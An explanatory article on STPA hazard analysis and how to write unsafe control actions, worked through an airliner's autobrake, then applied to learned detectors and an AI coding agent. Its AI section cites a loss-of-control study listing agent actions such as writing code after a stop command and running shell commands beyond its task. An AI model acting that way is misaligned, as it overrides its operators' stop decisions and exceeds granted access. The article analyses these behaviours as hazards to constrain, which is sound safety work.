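# Identifying unsafe control actions in STPA for AI-enabled systems: the manual method and its automation

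## How STPA treats safety as a control problem

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out, before an accident happens, how a system could cause one. For every command that some part of the system can give, analysts ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous. Each answer is an unsafe control action (UCA). STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, published in 2004 and explained at greater length in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). The usual practical guide to STPA is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Engineers have used the method on aircraft, cars, medical devices, nuclear plants and missile defence.

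### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's premise is that a system can cause a disaster while every part of it works as designed. One standard example is an Airbus A320 landing on a very wet runway. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft on the ground. Deploying them in the air is dangerous, so software blocks them until it detects certain signs of a landing. Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, lists these as 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The A320's wheels hydroplaned and the conditions were not met, and the pilots could not override the block. The reversers did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, although the software had worked as designed.

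Leveson and Thomas explain the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. The lander had to shut off its descent engines as soon as it touched down, and it used sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. Unfolding the legs also triggered the sensors. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't include it, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

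STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor or a minimum distance between two aircraft. A pilot, a program, a mechanical interlock, a manager or a regulator can enforce these limits. Component failures are one way control can fail. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, defines risk by how effectively the controls can enforce the limits, whereas the traditional definition combines the probability of failures with their severity.

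In a failure modes and effects analysis, an older method, engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In a fault tree, another older method, they start from an unwanted event and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Both methods suit parts that wear out at known rates. They lead to targets such as one that Leveson and Thomas cite from ARP 4761, the aviation industry's safety-assessment guideline: loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected takeoff must occur less than five times in ten million flights. The A320's landing rule has no failure rate to use in calculating such a probability. An analyst could still include the rule in a fault tree, but would have to think of it first.

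How much more STPA finds than traditional methods is less settled than its developers suggest. Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations they refer to, STPA found every scenario the traditional methods found and many more, at lower cost, but the only support they point to is workshop presentations. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a test that involved more outsiders. Specialists from the US, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the UN's civil aviation body and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessment. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed, and saw the systems' operational record only afterwards. This is decent evidence that STPA can find flaws that standard assessment misses, but the trial was not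 independent, since Thomas co-wrote the Handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

An MIT report used STPA to rework the wheel-brake example in ARP 4761 and identified hazards that the guideline's process omits, particularly in software, human factors and operations. The report's conclusion appears in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 thread on a system-safety mailing list. Replying in that thread, Ladkin (2014) accepted that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of overgeneralising from the result. That caution seems right, because a worked example is there to teach a procedure, and a team certifying a real brake system might well go further.

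### The four steps, on an aircraft's wheel brakes

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps and use the wheel brakes of an airliner to explain them.

In the first step, stakeholders define the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses they will not accept. In the braking example, these include loss of life or injury, and loss of or damage to the aircraft. The losses can also extend beyond safety in the ordinary sense. For a pump that lets hospital patients dose their own painkillers, Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, counts unrelieved pain as a loss alongside death and injury.

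The analysts derive hazards from the losses. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. STPA separates hazards from losses because designers control only part of what turns a hazard into a loss. Engineers at a nuclear plant have some control over a release of radioactive material but none over the wind, so the release is the hazard. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and naming causes this early narrows the search.

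For the aircraft, one hazard is that it comes too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas break this down into more specific hazards, among them:

- deceleration is insufficient on landing, after a rejected takeoff or during taxiing;
- deceleration occurs after V1 during takeoff, V1 being the point beyond which stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, the aircraft must decelerate within a specified number of seconds of landing, and must not decelerate after V1. The rest of the analysis uses the losses, hazards and constraints from this first step.

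In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Controllers appear above the things they control. Downward arrows are control actions, the commands a controller can give, and upward arrows are feedback. The diagram is functional, so a single arrow can represent a chain of buttons, cables and radio links. A downward arrow shows only that the controller can send a command, which may not be followed.

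The flight crew is at the top of the braking loop, a computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) is below it, and the wheels and their hydraulic brakes are at the bottom. The BSCU includes the autobrake, which applies the brakes automatically on landing or when the crew rejects a takeoff. The crew can arm or disarm the autobrake and switch the BSCU on or off, and the BSCU commands the brakes. Wheel speeds and other signals go back to the BSCU, and reports of BSCU faults go to the crew. The crew can also bypass the BSCU and brake by hand.

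Every controller in such a diagram has a process model: what it takes to be true of the thing it controls. In a human controller this is a mental model; in software, as Leveson notes, it may sit in the variables that the program uses to choose its commands. Analysts can use the process model to work out what feedback a controller needs. They start from a duty, ask what the controller must know to carry it out, and then look for a signal that could supply the knowledge. For the brake control unit the result looks like this:

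| Duty of the brake control unit | What its process model must contain | Feedback that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the brakes when the crew asks | Whether the crew is requesting braking | Brake pedal applied |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | Whether the aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds; inertial reference unit (a motion sensor) |
| Brake automatically on landing or rejected takeoff | Whether the aircraft has landed; whether the crew has rejected the takeoff | Weight on wheels; throttle lever angle |

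The second step passes on the list of control actions, and the third step goes through them one at a time in search of UCAs. No command is unsafe in every situation, or engineers would have left it out of the design, so the analysts look for the context in which it leads to a hazard. They consider four ways for this to happen: the controller withholds the action, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Two of the UCAs for the brake control unit are:

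- the autobrake does not give the brake command during the landing roll although the crew has armed it, which leads to insufficient deceleration;
- the autobrake gives the brake command during a normal takeoff, which can lead to deceleration after V1.

Inverting each UCA gives a constraint on the controller. For example, the autobrake must brake during the landing roll when armed, and must not brake during a normal takeoff.

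Older papers call the identification of UCAs "Step 1", while newer ones, following the Handbook, call the same step "Step 3". Earlier authors treated the losses, hazards and control structure as groundwork that came before the analysis itself. The contents list of *An STPA Primer* (2013) follows this order, with "engineering foundations" first, then UCAs, then their causes.

The fourth step develops loss scenarios, which explain how things could go wrong. Some scenarios work backwards from a UCA, such as an armed autobrake failing to brake during the landing roll. In one explanation from the Handbook, the anti-skid function releases and reapplies the brakes, wheel speed momentarily reads zero, and the autobrake unit's process model then indicates that the aircraft has stopped. In another, the unit does not detect the touchdown because the wheels are hydroplaning or because filtering delays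 the speed signal. Other scenarios start from a safe command that has no effect. For example, the unit commands braking, but the system is in an alternate mode that bypasses the unit, or hydraulic pressure is too low. The scenarios then inform design changes, further requirements and test cases.

### What a missed action costs

Each step builds on the previous one, so an oversight in the third step affects the steps after it. Suppose the team never thinks of the autobrake braking during a normal takeoff. The constraint against decelerating after V1 still stands, but Leveson and Thomas trace it to a duty of the crew, who decide when braking is needed, and not to any of the three duties in the table. The rule that the brake control unit must not brake during a normal takeoff enters the analysis only when someone writes down the UCA and inverts it. The team also wouldn't ask what could lead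 the unit to register a landing while the aircraft is accelerating, because that question starts from the UCA.

A team that missed the UCA could still find some of the later scenarios, because scenarios about commands that are not carried out properly start from the control action. In one of them, a hydraulic valve fails and the brakes come on during takeoff without any command. The team might find the faulty valve, but it would then have a requirement for the valve and none for the software.

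An omission from the control structure does more damage, because the third step covers only the commands in the diagram. If the analysts forget that the crew can switch off the brake control unit, they will not consider what happens when the crew does so just when the anti-skid function is needed. Some other errors come to light in the fourth step. Missing feedback can surface when the analysts ask what information a controller would have needed, and a command mistakenly drawn as feedback will also be examined there. Leveson and Thomas also allow teams to start with an incomplete diagram early in a project and refine it as the analysis exposes gaps. But somebody has to notice the gap and go back to the second step. No later step involves searching for missing controllers or commands, so a UCA table can look complete even when the diagram is incomplete.

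### When a system counts as AI-enabled

For the purposes of STPA, a system is AI-enabled if at least one controller, or the source of a controller's feedback, is a trained model, meaning a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. In the braking loop, a trained model might act as a controller by setting the brake pressure, or it might provide feedback by estimating runway grip from camera images for a conventional autobrake. Both variants are invented, and the brake control unit in the Handbook is ordinary software. A language model that helps engineers write the hazard analysis does not make the aircraft AI-enabled, because it is not part of the control loop.

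Thomas and Van Houdt include AI systems among the sources of accidents that STAMP covers, along with functions that create hazards by operating as intended. STAMP suits AI in one respect, because a trained model can give a dangerous output without any part of it breaking. The process model is harder to locate in an AI system. In a conventional brake controller, an engineer can point to the variable that records whether the aircraft has landed, but a trained model may have no such variable.

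## How an analyst identifies unsafe control actions by hand

In the third step of STPA, an analyst chooses one command from the control structure, such as the autobrake's brake command, and considers the four UCA types in turn. For each type, the analyst imagines situations in which the command or its absence could be dangerous, and decides whether it would lead to one of the hazards from the first step. If so, the analyst writes the UCA as a sentence, links it to the hazard and inverts it into a constraint on the controller. The analyst repeats this process for each command.

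Analysts usually record UCAs in a table with a row for each command and a column for each UCA type. A cell may hold several UCAs or none.

In *An STPA Primer*, Thomas uses the doors of a Boston subway train to show why an analyst needs to consider context. Opening the doors is dangerous while the train is moving but necessary when it has stopped at a platform.

### The four UCA types

A command is *not provided* when the controller does not give it in a situation that requires it. An example is an armed autobrake that does not brake during the landing roll.

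*Provided* is the broadest type, and Leveson and Thomas divide it into three cases. In the first, no version of the command is safe in the given context. For example, even gentle braking is wrong during a normal takeoff. In the second and third, the command is right for the context, but its size or direction is wrong. The autobrake commands a particular amount of braking, so during the landing roll it could command too little to slow the aircraft in time, or brake harder on one side and turn the aircraft.

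Errors of size and direction count as "provided" because the controller gave the command on time, but with a dangerous value. An analyst who checks only whether the command was provided will miss these errors, since the autobrake is supposed to brake after landing. They arise only for commands that specify an amount or direction, so a command to switch a unit off cannot have them.

*Wrong timing or order* applies to a command that would have been safe at another moment. The autobrake might start braking too long after touchdown, or start before touchdown, which could burst the tyres. The *Primer* gives an example of wrong order from the H-II Transfer Vehicle, a Japanese spacecraft that docked with the International Space Station. The station's crew had to deactivate the spacecraft before capturing it with a robot arm, so capturing it first was a UCA.

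*Wrong duration* applies only to commands that a controller keeps up over time. If the autobrake's command is continuous, the brakes stay on for as long as the autobrake sends it, so braking can begin at the right moment and still end too soon. Engineers could instead give the autobrake two separate commands, one to start braking and one to stop. Neither has a meaningful duration, so this category doesn't apply to them. The analyst then records releasing the brakes too soon in another cell, as a stop command that the autobrake gives too early. Leveson and Thomas point out that the analysis covers the same problems either way.

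They also call the four types provably complete. This is plausible because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and timing and duration are particular ways of getting that wrong. The types overlap for the same reason. A late brake command, for example, is also a missing one until it arrives. In the *Primer*, Leveson accepts such duplicates and lets analysts delete one, or keep both and carry only one forward. So two equally good tables may have different numbers of UCAs in the same column. A table can still be incomplete, because an analyst can consider all four types and not think of the context that matters.

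### The brake command, worked through

To link the UCAs for the brake command to hazards, the analyst needs the hazard from the first step, H-4, and four of the ten more specific hazards that Leveson and Thomas derive from it:

- H-4: the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground;
- H-4.1: deceleration is insufficient;
- H-4.2: asymmetric deceleration steers the aircraft towards other objects;
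- H-4.3: deceleration occurs after V1;
- H-4.6: acceleration is insufficient during takeoff.

The first six UCAs in the table below are their worked example. The seventh comes from a longer table in their appendix, with a link and a constraint added here to match the rest. "X" stands for a number the engineers have yet to set.

| UCA type | UCA | Hazard | Constraint on the autobrake |
|---|---|---|---|
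| Not provided | The autobrake does not give the brake command during the landing roll when armed | H-4.1 | Must brake during the landing roll when armed |
| Provided | The autobrake gives the brake command during a normal takeoff | H-4.3, H-4.6 | Must not brake during a normal takeoff |
| Provided (amount) | The autobrake commands too little braking during the landing roll | H-4.1 | Must not command less than level X during the landing roll |
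| Provided (direction) | The autobrake commands asymmetric braking during the landing roll | H-4.1, H-4.2 | Must not brake asymmetrically during the landing roll |
| Wrong timing or order | The autobrake gives the brake command more than X seconds after touchdown | H-4.1 | Must brake within X seconds of touchdown |
| Wrong duration (too short) | The autobrake stops braking during the landing roll before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed X | H-4.1 | Must not stop braking before taxi speed X |
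| Wrong duration (too long) | The autobrake keeps braking for more than X seconds during the landing roll, so that the aircraft stops on the runway | H-4 | Must not keep braking for more than X seconds during the landing roll |

Braking during a normal takeoff can lead to two hazards, depending on when it happens. Before V1 it reduces the aircraft's acceleration (H-4.6), and after V1 it leads to H-4.3. Analysts need to check links like these. Leveson and Thomas correctly list H-4.6 in their table, but elsewhere they tag the same UCA with H-4.5, their number for asymmetric acceleration.

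The seventh UCA is hazardous because an aircraft that stops on an active runway may have another one landing behind it. None of the ten specific hazards covers braking too much after landing, so the table links this UCA to the general hazard, H-4. Leveson and Thomas treat a UCA that matches no hazard as a sign that the hazard list may be incomplete, and advise analysts to revise the list. H-4 covers this case, but an analyst who relies on the specific hazards could add one for excessive deceleration during the landing roll.

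The constraints take much less thought to write than the UCAs. Thomas has a pattern for each type: the controller shall give the command when a certain condition holds, shall not give it when another does, shall give it within a given number of seconds of an event, and shall stop giving it within a given number of seconds of an event. The last pattern suits a command that lasts too long. For one that ends too soon, the analyst has to write "must not stop before" instead. In both cases the analysis shows that the design needs a limit, but someone still has to work out its value.

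### A cell with two UCAs and a cell with none

The duration cell in the table holds two UCAs because the autobrake can stop braking too soon or brake for too long, and the consequences differ. Inverting these UCAs gives a lower and an upper limit on braking time. A single entry, "the autobrake brakes for the wrong length of time", would invert to "the autobrake must brake for the right length of time", which is too vague to design or test against.

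The crew's command to switch off the brake control unit has UCAs in only three of its four cells. The crew can fail to switch the unit off when the braking system behaves abnormally, switch it off when the anti-skid function is needed and the system is working normally, or switch it off too early, before the autobrake or anti-skid function has finished. The fourth cell, which covers commands that last too long or too short a time, is empty because switching the unit off takes no meaningful length of time.

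The unit could still stay off for too long. Leveson and Thomas cover this under the power-on command, which the crew might give too late or not at all. They write "N/A" in the duration cell for the power-off command and explain why. One of their review checks is to confirm, for every cell marked this way, that that type of unsafe control action really doesn't apply.

In the *Primer*, a blank cell means that the command cannot be unsafe in that way. But a cell also stays blank when nobody has considered it, and a reader can't tell the difference. In the appendix to the Handbook, the "provided" cell for switching the brake control unit on is blank, with no reason given. One possible unsafe case is that the crew switches off a faulty unit to brake by other means, then switches it back on during the landing roll. The analysts may have considered this case and dismissed it, or they may have left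 the table unfinished. A brief reason in the cell would have shown which.

In March 2025 SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued the first STPA standard for use in any industry, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). It covers what an STPA team must do, and a companion document of recommended practices covers how. Vernacchia (2025), who chairs the task force behind the standard, explains in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that each sub-step has required deliverables, which the team must document. Vernacchia adds that companies can use the standard to meet contractual or regulatory requirements. A customer or regulator who took no part in the analysis may therefore need to read the UCA table.

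### Writing the sentence

A well-formed UCA has five parts. The table shows them for the autobrake and for an example from Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, in which a car's computer shifts the transmission into park.

| Part | Autobrake | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Source: the controller | The autobrake | The computer |
| Type | gives | gives |
| Control action | the brake command | the shift-to-park command |
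| Context | during a normal takeoff | while the vehicle is moving |
| Link to hazard | [H-4.3] | [H-1] |

The parts can come in another order if that reads better. In the *Primer*, Thomas listed only four, without the link to a hazard. Adding the link is useful because the analyst must then name the harm. The analyst already has four of the five parts before writing the sentence. The source and the control action come from the control structure, the type from the column heading, and the hazard from the list made in the first step. Only the context is new, and most writing errors occur there.

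| Faulty version | What is wrong | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| The autobrake gives the brake command, resulting in a collision | A future effect replaces the context | The autobrake gives the brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3] |
| The autobrake gives the brake command when its process model wrongly indicates a landing | A cause replaces the context | The autobrake gives the brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3] |
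| The crew switches off the brake control unit [H-4.1] | The context is missing | The crew switches off the brake control unit when anti-skid is needed and the braking system is working normally [H-4.1] |
| The autobrake gives the brake command inappropriately during takeoff | A vague word hides the context | The autobrake gives the brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3, H-4.6] |

Leveson and Thomas use the first two errors as warnings. The third is made up for illustration, and the fourth closely follows an entry in their appendix.

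An effect can't replace a context because it doesn't tell the designer what to do. Inverting the first faulty version gives the rule "the autobrake must not give a brake command that results in a collision", which no engineer can build into the autobrake without knowing when braking would cause a collision. Analysts may add the effect to the context if the link to the hazard isn't obvious.

Writing a cause in place of the context is a subtler mistake, because the result can look more informative than the correct sentence. A UCA that mentions only the false reading leads to a constraint that misses other reasons the autobrake could brake during a takeoff, such as a flaw in its control logic. The analyst should write down what is true of the aircraft and leave the reasons to the fourth step. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) separates context from cause for the Mars Polar Lander. The UCA is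 that the computer gives the command to disable the thrusters when the spacecraft is in the air. The false touchdown signal, and the process model it led to, are the causes of the UCA.

The fourth error matters because of the word "normal". The autobrake must brake if the crew rejects a takeoff, so "during takeoff" covers both situations where braking is dangerous and situations where it is necessary. The reader can tell from "inappropriately" that the writer had some distinction in mind, but not which one. The *Primer* has similar entries, such as a flight crew that "aborts unnecessarily". Even people who developed the method write this way, so others will too, and a finished table is worth searching for such words.

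Leveson and Thomas also have reviewers check that every UCA is linked to at least one hazard, that the analyst has considered too much, too little and the wrong direction for any command that carries a value, and that the table records any assumptions or special reasoning. Recording assumptions is useful when a UCA depends on the design. For instance, whether the crew endangers the aircraft by not arming the autobrake before takeoff depends on whether the autobrake is responsible for braking after a rejected takeoff, and the appendix states that assumption beside the entry.

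### Why an existing safeguard does not remove a UCA

Leveson and Thomas hold that an analyst should not leave out a UCA because the design already protects against it. For example, it is a UCA for the autobrake not to command braking during the landing roll, even though the crew can brake by hand. STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard may not work or may not be enough. They add that nobody would deliberately design an autobrake not to brake just because the crew has another way to do it. Ideally, the analysis also comes before the safeguards, so that engineers can use the UCAs to decide which ones to build. If the design already exists, they can use the UCAs to judge its safeguards.

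Analysts apply the same rule to the rest of the environment. If the autobrake brakes early in a normal takeoff, the crew may switch it off at once with no harm done. But braking during a normal takeoff is still a UCA, because it could also happen, however rarely, just after V1 with a strong tailwind, and the aircraft would then run off the runway.

*UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (向山, 2025), a short Japanese guide to identifying UCAs, advises analysts not to ask at this stage whether a UCA could really happen, because the fourth step deals with that. The one exception is a UCA that makes logical sense but plainly cannot occur, which the analyst may omit and note the reason. This keeps the table to a manageable length, but it fits poorly with the rule about safeguards, since "it cannot occur" often means "something in the design prevents it". An omission seems safe only if the reason would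 still hold after a malfunction or a change to the design.

### Listing cells and judging them

The work described so far has two parts that call for very different abilities. The first is listing every combination the analyst must consider, and the second is judging each one by finding its contexts and deciding whether a hazard follows.

向山 divides the work into two steps. In the first, which is almost mechanical, the analyst combines one hazard, one control action and one UCA type into a sentence. The resulting sentence, such as "the brake control unit gives the brake command, which leads to deceleration after V1", often makes little sense on its own. In the second step, the analyst has to find a context that completes it, which takes experience, knowledge, common sense and imagination. The analyst repeats both steps for every combination of hazard, control action and the four UCA types.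 Leveson and Thomas start from the control action and add the hazard at the end, but they divide the work in the same way.

Once the control structure is finished, a clerk or a short program could draw the empty table. There are four UCA types, so the table has four cells for each command. The appendix to the Handbook covers six braking commands, five from the crew and one from the autobrake, so it has 24 cells.

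The table's 24 cells hold 37 UCAs. Nineteen cells have at least one, two are marked "N/A" and three are blank. The autobrake's brake command has 13 UCAs in the appendix and six in the main text. The main text gives only a partial example, so the difference isn't evidence of an oversight. But both versions have the same four cells and look orderly, so the layout doesn't show whether UCAs are missing.

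Judging whether a control action is unsafe can require knowledge that isn't in the control structure, as one of the additional UCAs shows. After takeoff, the autobrake may need to brake the wheels while the aircraft is in the air, because wheels that are still spinning can damage equipment as the landing gear retracts. The prompt was only "brake command, not provided", so an analyst has to know this about landing gear to identify the UCA.

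Deciding whether a hazard follows can be just as demanding. To see why switching off the brake control unit is dangerous on a slippery runway, the analyst has to know that the unit also provides the anti-skid function. Even marking a cell "N/A" can require knowing the design well enough to tell whether a command is continuous. Training helps with some of this, but it can't supply knowledge of a particular aircraft. Thomas estimates that becoming proficient in STPA as a whole takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction.

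向山 argues that working through a template makes the analysis somewhat more objective and complete than looking at the control structure and thinking up accidents. That seems right for what the template prompts the analyst to consider. It ensures that someone considers the brake command under each type of unsafe control action, but not that they think of a normal takeoff, a rejected one and the moment after the wheels leave the ground.

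Leveson recalls in the *Primer* that her group at first relied on expert review to find missing or incorrect entries in its hand-made tables. Thomas then developed a formal procedure that lists combinations of conditions in a context table, and when the group applied it to its earlier tables, it "invariably found missing entries". This recollection is informal and gives no numbers, but the group had no obvious reason to disparage its own work. Leveson adds that the formal procedure can still fail if engineers leave out a condition that matters, or if they consider the right condition but wrongly decide that the command is safe. She expected wrong decisions to be the more common failure.

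A reviewer can catch a mistake in listing by comparing the table with the control structure, because a missing command has no row. A mistake in judging leaves no visible gap, because a cell with one UCA looks the same whether or not the analyst missed a second. In the *Primer*, Leveson suggests that one person can identify the UCAs and others can review them later, but the reviewers will notice a missing context only if they think of it themselves.

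## Unsafe control actions when a controller is a learned model

A UCA does not include its causes, so "the system does not brake when a pedestrian is in the path" is the same UCA whether engineers wrote the controller's rules or trained a model on examples. Analysts also look for UCAs the same way in both cases.

### Emergency braking with a learned pedestrian detector

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when a collision is about to happen. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) analyses such a system for a car that drives itself without help from a human driver. The emergency-braking controller commands a braking force between 0 and 100%, the brakes apply it, and sensors send back data on the car and its surroundings.

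Two distances matter for the UCAs. The minimum safe distance is a fixed gap the car must keep from whatever is in front of it. The collision-imminent braking distance is longer and depends on speed, weather and road surface. The emergency system must act once an object is closer than this. The hazards include failing to keep the minimum safe distance from a mobile object ahead (AH1) and exposing the occupants to harmful g-forces (AH3), since hard braking can injure them even without a collision.

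Suppose a trained model finds pedestrians in the camera images and passes their positions to the controller. The first UCA in the table is adapted from Sharma and colleagues, and the rest of the table is made up for illustration.

| UCA type | UCA | Hazard | A possible cause in the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not give the brake command when a pedestrian is in the path and closer than the collision-imminent braking distance | AH1 | The training images showed few wheelchair users, and the detector misses one |
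| Provided | The controller commands full braking when the path is clear | AH3 | The detector reports a person printed on an advertisement as a pedestrian |
| Wrong timing or order | The controller gives the brake command more than X seconds after a pedestrian in the path comes closer than the collision-imminent braking distance | AH1 | The detector does not recognise a half-hidden pedestrian until they step out from behind a van |
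| Wrong duration | The controller stops braking while the pedestrian is still in the path and the car is still moving | AH1 | The detector loses the pedestrian when they bend down |

Only the last column shows whether the detector is learned. The constraints are the same either way. For example, the controller must brake when a pedestrian is in the path and closer than the collision-imminent braking distance.

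A learned detector makes it more tempting to write a cause instead of the context, as in "the controller does not brake when the detector misses a pedestrian". That wording leaves out other causes, such as delayed camera images and badly calculated braking distances.

The analyst must also recheck assumptions that used to be harmless. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the predicted paths of surrounding objects are available to the braking system, which is a reasonable way to limit an analysis of the braking logic. But if a trained model supplies the predictions, this assumption excludes much of what could go wrong, so the analyst should drop it before the fourth step.

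### A process model that nobody can read

The detector in the example has a readable output, perhaps a position and a confidence score. It computes the position from pixels using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read a rule from them. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen spreads while a ship refuels. Engineers find it hard to understand that system's behaviour and locate faults because it learned its rules from finite data.

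Even less of the controller is readable when a model also chooses the command. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) analysed emergency braking by a model trained through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The model estimates the future reward for each available action, and the system uses these estimates to choose one. Such a controller may have no variable for "a pedestrian is in the path", only estimates that favour braking when someone is there.

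Analysts can still specify what the process model must contain. For example, a controller that brakes for pedestrians must be able to tell a person in the road from a person on the pavement. A reviewer can check ordinary software for that distinction by reading the code, but a learned model has to be tested for it, and the tests cover only the situations the testers included. This mostly affects the fourth step, because the UCA depends on where the pedestrian is, not on how the controller represents them.

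### Contexts in an open environment

The contexts for an aircraft's autobrake come from a fairly small set of flight phases and conditions, but street driving has no such set. Engineers often use learned models where they can't write down every case, so learned controllers tend to have an open-ended list of contexts.

Sharma and colleagues had this problem when classifying the objects a car might hit. They began with categories such as vehicles, pedestrians and stationary objects, but a stationary dustbin can start rolling in the wind. They then chose "mobile" and "immobile", based on whether an object can move. A mailbox marked on the car's map is immobile, but becomes mobile if a storm tears it from its bolts.

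A UCA needs to state only the conditions that make the command unsafe, so broad categories work well. "A mobile object is in the path" covers a dustbin even if no analyst thought of dustbins. The list of things that could confuse the detector, such as costumes, snow and reflections, is endless, but these are causes of the UCA and don't need to appear in it.

Some missing contexts are not causes, however. Suppose a car brakes for someone walking on the far side of a railway crossing and stops on the tracks. The detector has worked correctly, and braking for a pedestrian is normally right. An analyst has to think of the railway crossing to find this UCA, and broadening the definition of "pedestrian" would not help.

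One response is to treat operation outside the tested conditions as a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) does this for an AI coding agent. One of its hazards is that the agent receives a problem beyond its "validated operational profile", the range of work for which it has been validated. The matching constraints require the developer to define and enforce the limits of that range, and to stop the task or increase oversight if the agent goes beyond them. For the car, this could mean allowing it to drive only on road types and in weather for which engineers have tested the detector.

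This approach doesn't require a complete list of dangers, but something has to recognise when the car has left the tested conditions. Heavy snow is much easier to recognise than a new kind of scooter. Flehmig and colleagues avoid depending on such recognition by having their model only advise the operators, while a separate conventional system stops refuelling when the hydrogen reaches a flammable concentration. This works because a simple measurement defines the danger. Emergency braking has no equally simple test for "a person is in the way", which is why engineers want a learned detector.

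### Commands made of text

The brake command has one value, the braking force, but a language-model agent (a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out the steps of a task) can produce almost any text and issue commands to other software. Analysts can't fill in four cells for every possible output, so they have to sort the outputs into groups first.

Carlucci and colleagues studied how a company developing advanced AI could lose control of a coding agent that its own staff use. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The agent is also a controlled process, because the other two can command it. It has just two control actions of its own, writing code and executing shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. Two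 of its UCAs are:

- the agent writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task or issued a stop command;
- the agent executes shell commands that exceed the scope of the assigned task.

With five more control actions for the people, the whole table has only 28 cells, but each group is very broad. Shell commands range from listing the files in a folder to deleting a database, so whether a command is unsafe depends on what "exceed the scope" means. Inverting the UCA gives the constraint that the agent must not exceed the scope of its task, and engineers can't enforce that until someone defines the scope. An analyst could instead group commands by effect, such as reading, changing or deleting data. A UCA for deleting data might be "the agent deletes files when no backup exists", which is much easier to turn into a safeguard. Each new group adds four cells, so it makes sense to split the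 groups where the consequences differ most.

A broad group can also hide gaps. The table has 22 UCAs in 19 cells, and the other nine cells contain only a dash, including the whole column for wrong duration. Some dashes are easy to justify, since shutting down an agent has no meaningful duration. Others are doubtful, since a shell command can keep running after it has served its purpose. The timing cell for shell commands also has a dash, although executing commands after the engineer has cancelled the task seems as unsafe as writing code then. Carlucci and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and say that a full analysis would find more UCAs, so a dash may only mean that nobody pursued the question.

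Some of the links to hazards are also weak. In one UCA, the safety team shuts down an agent that is operating normally. The table links this to safeguards that don't match the agent's capabilities and to tasks beyond its tested range, but neither obviously follows from an unnecessary shutdown. A more direct danger is that the shutdown interrupts a change halfway and leaves the system corrupted. Carlucci and colleagues describe this in a loss scenario, but none of their eight hazards covers it, so an analyst could add one that does.

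Calls to a specific service are easier to group than free text, because each has a defined purpose. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) describe an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. It requests trail information through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. One of their hazards is that the system recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. A UCA for the assistant could be "the assistant recommends a trail when a wildfire has closed it". This UCA is invented, because Hong and colleagues analyse a control action by the data scientists who change the model or its prompts.

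### The people who build and run the model

The people who choose a model's training data, train it, release it and monitor it all control its behaviour. An analyst can draw them above the model in the control structure and look for their UCAs in the usual way. For the pedestrian detector, invented examples could include:

| Controller | UCA | UCA type |
|---|---|---|
| Data team | Approves training data for a car that will drive at night when the data show almost no pedestrians in the dark | Provided |
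| Training team | Selects a version with fewer false alarms when it misses more pedestrians than the current one | Provided |
| Release team | Installs a new version in cars before testing it with the braking controller | Wrong timing or order |
| Monitoring team | Does not withdraw a version when reports from the road show that it misses pedestrians | Not provided |

All four can lead to AH1. They are also useful because each gives a particular team a rule to follow, and a reviewer can check most of the contexts against project records.

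Analysts were slow to include learned controllers in STPA. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often autonomous vehicles. Fourteen used STPA unmodified, and many of the others combined it with another method. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process as well as the system in operation.

Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA to fill this gap. It extends the control structure to data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, as well as to the layers inside the model. In their emergency-braking example, one UCA for the developers is "incomplete reward function design". The developers might reward the model for avoiding collisions but neglect its secondary goals, so that it learns to brake wrongly. This danger is real, but the wording of the UCA lacks a context. A fuller version could be "the developers provide a reward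 function with no penalty for harsh braking when the car will carry passengers". This wording links the UCA directly to harmful g-forces.

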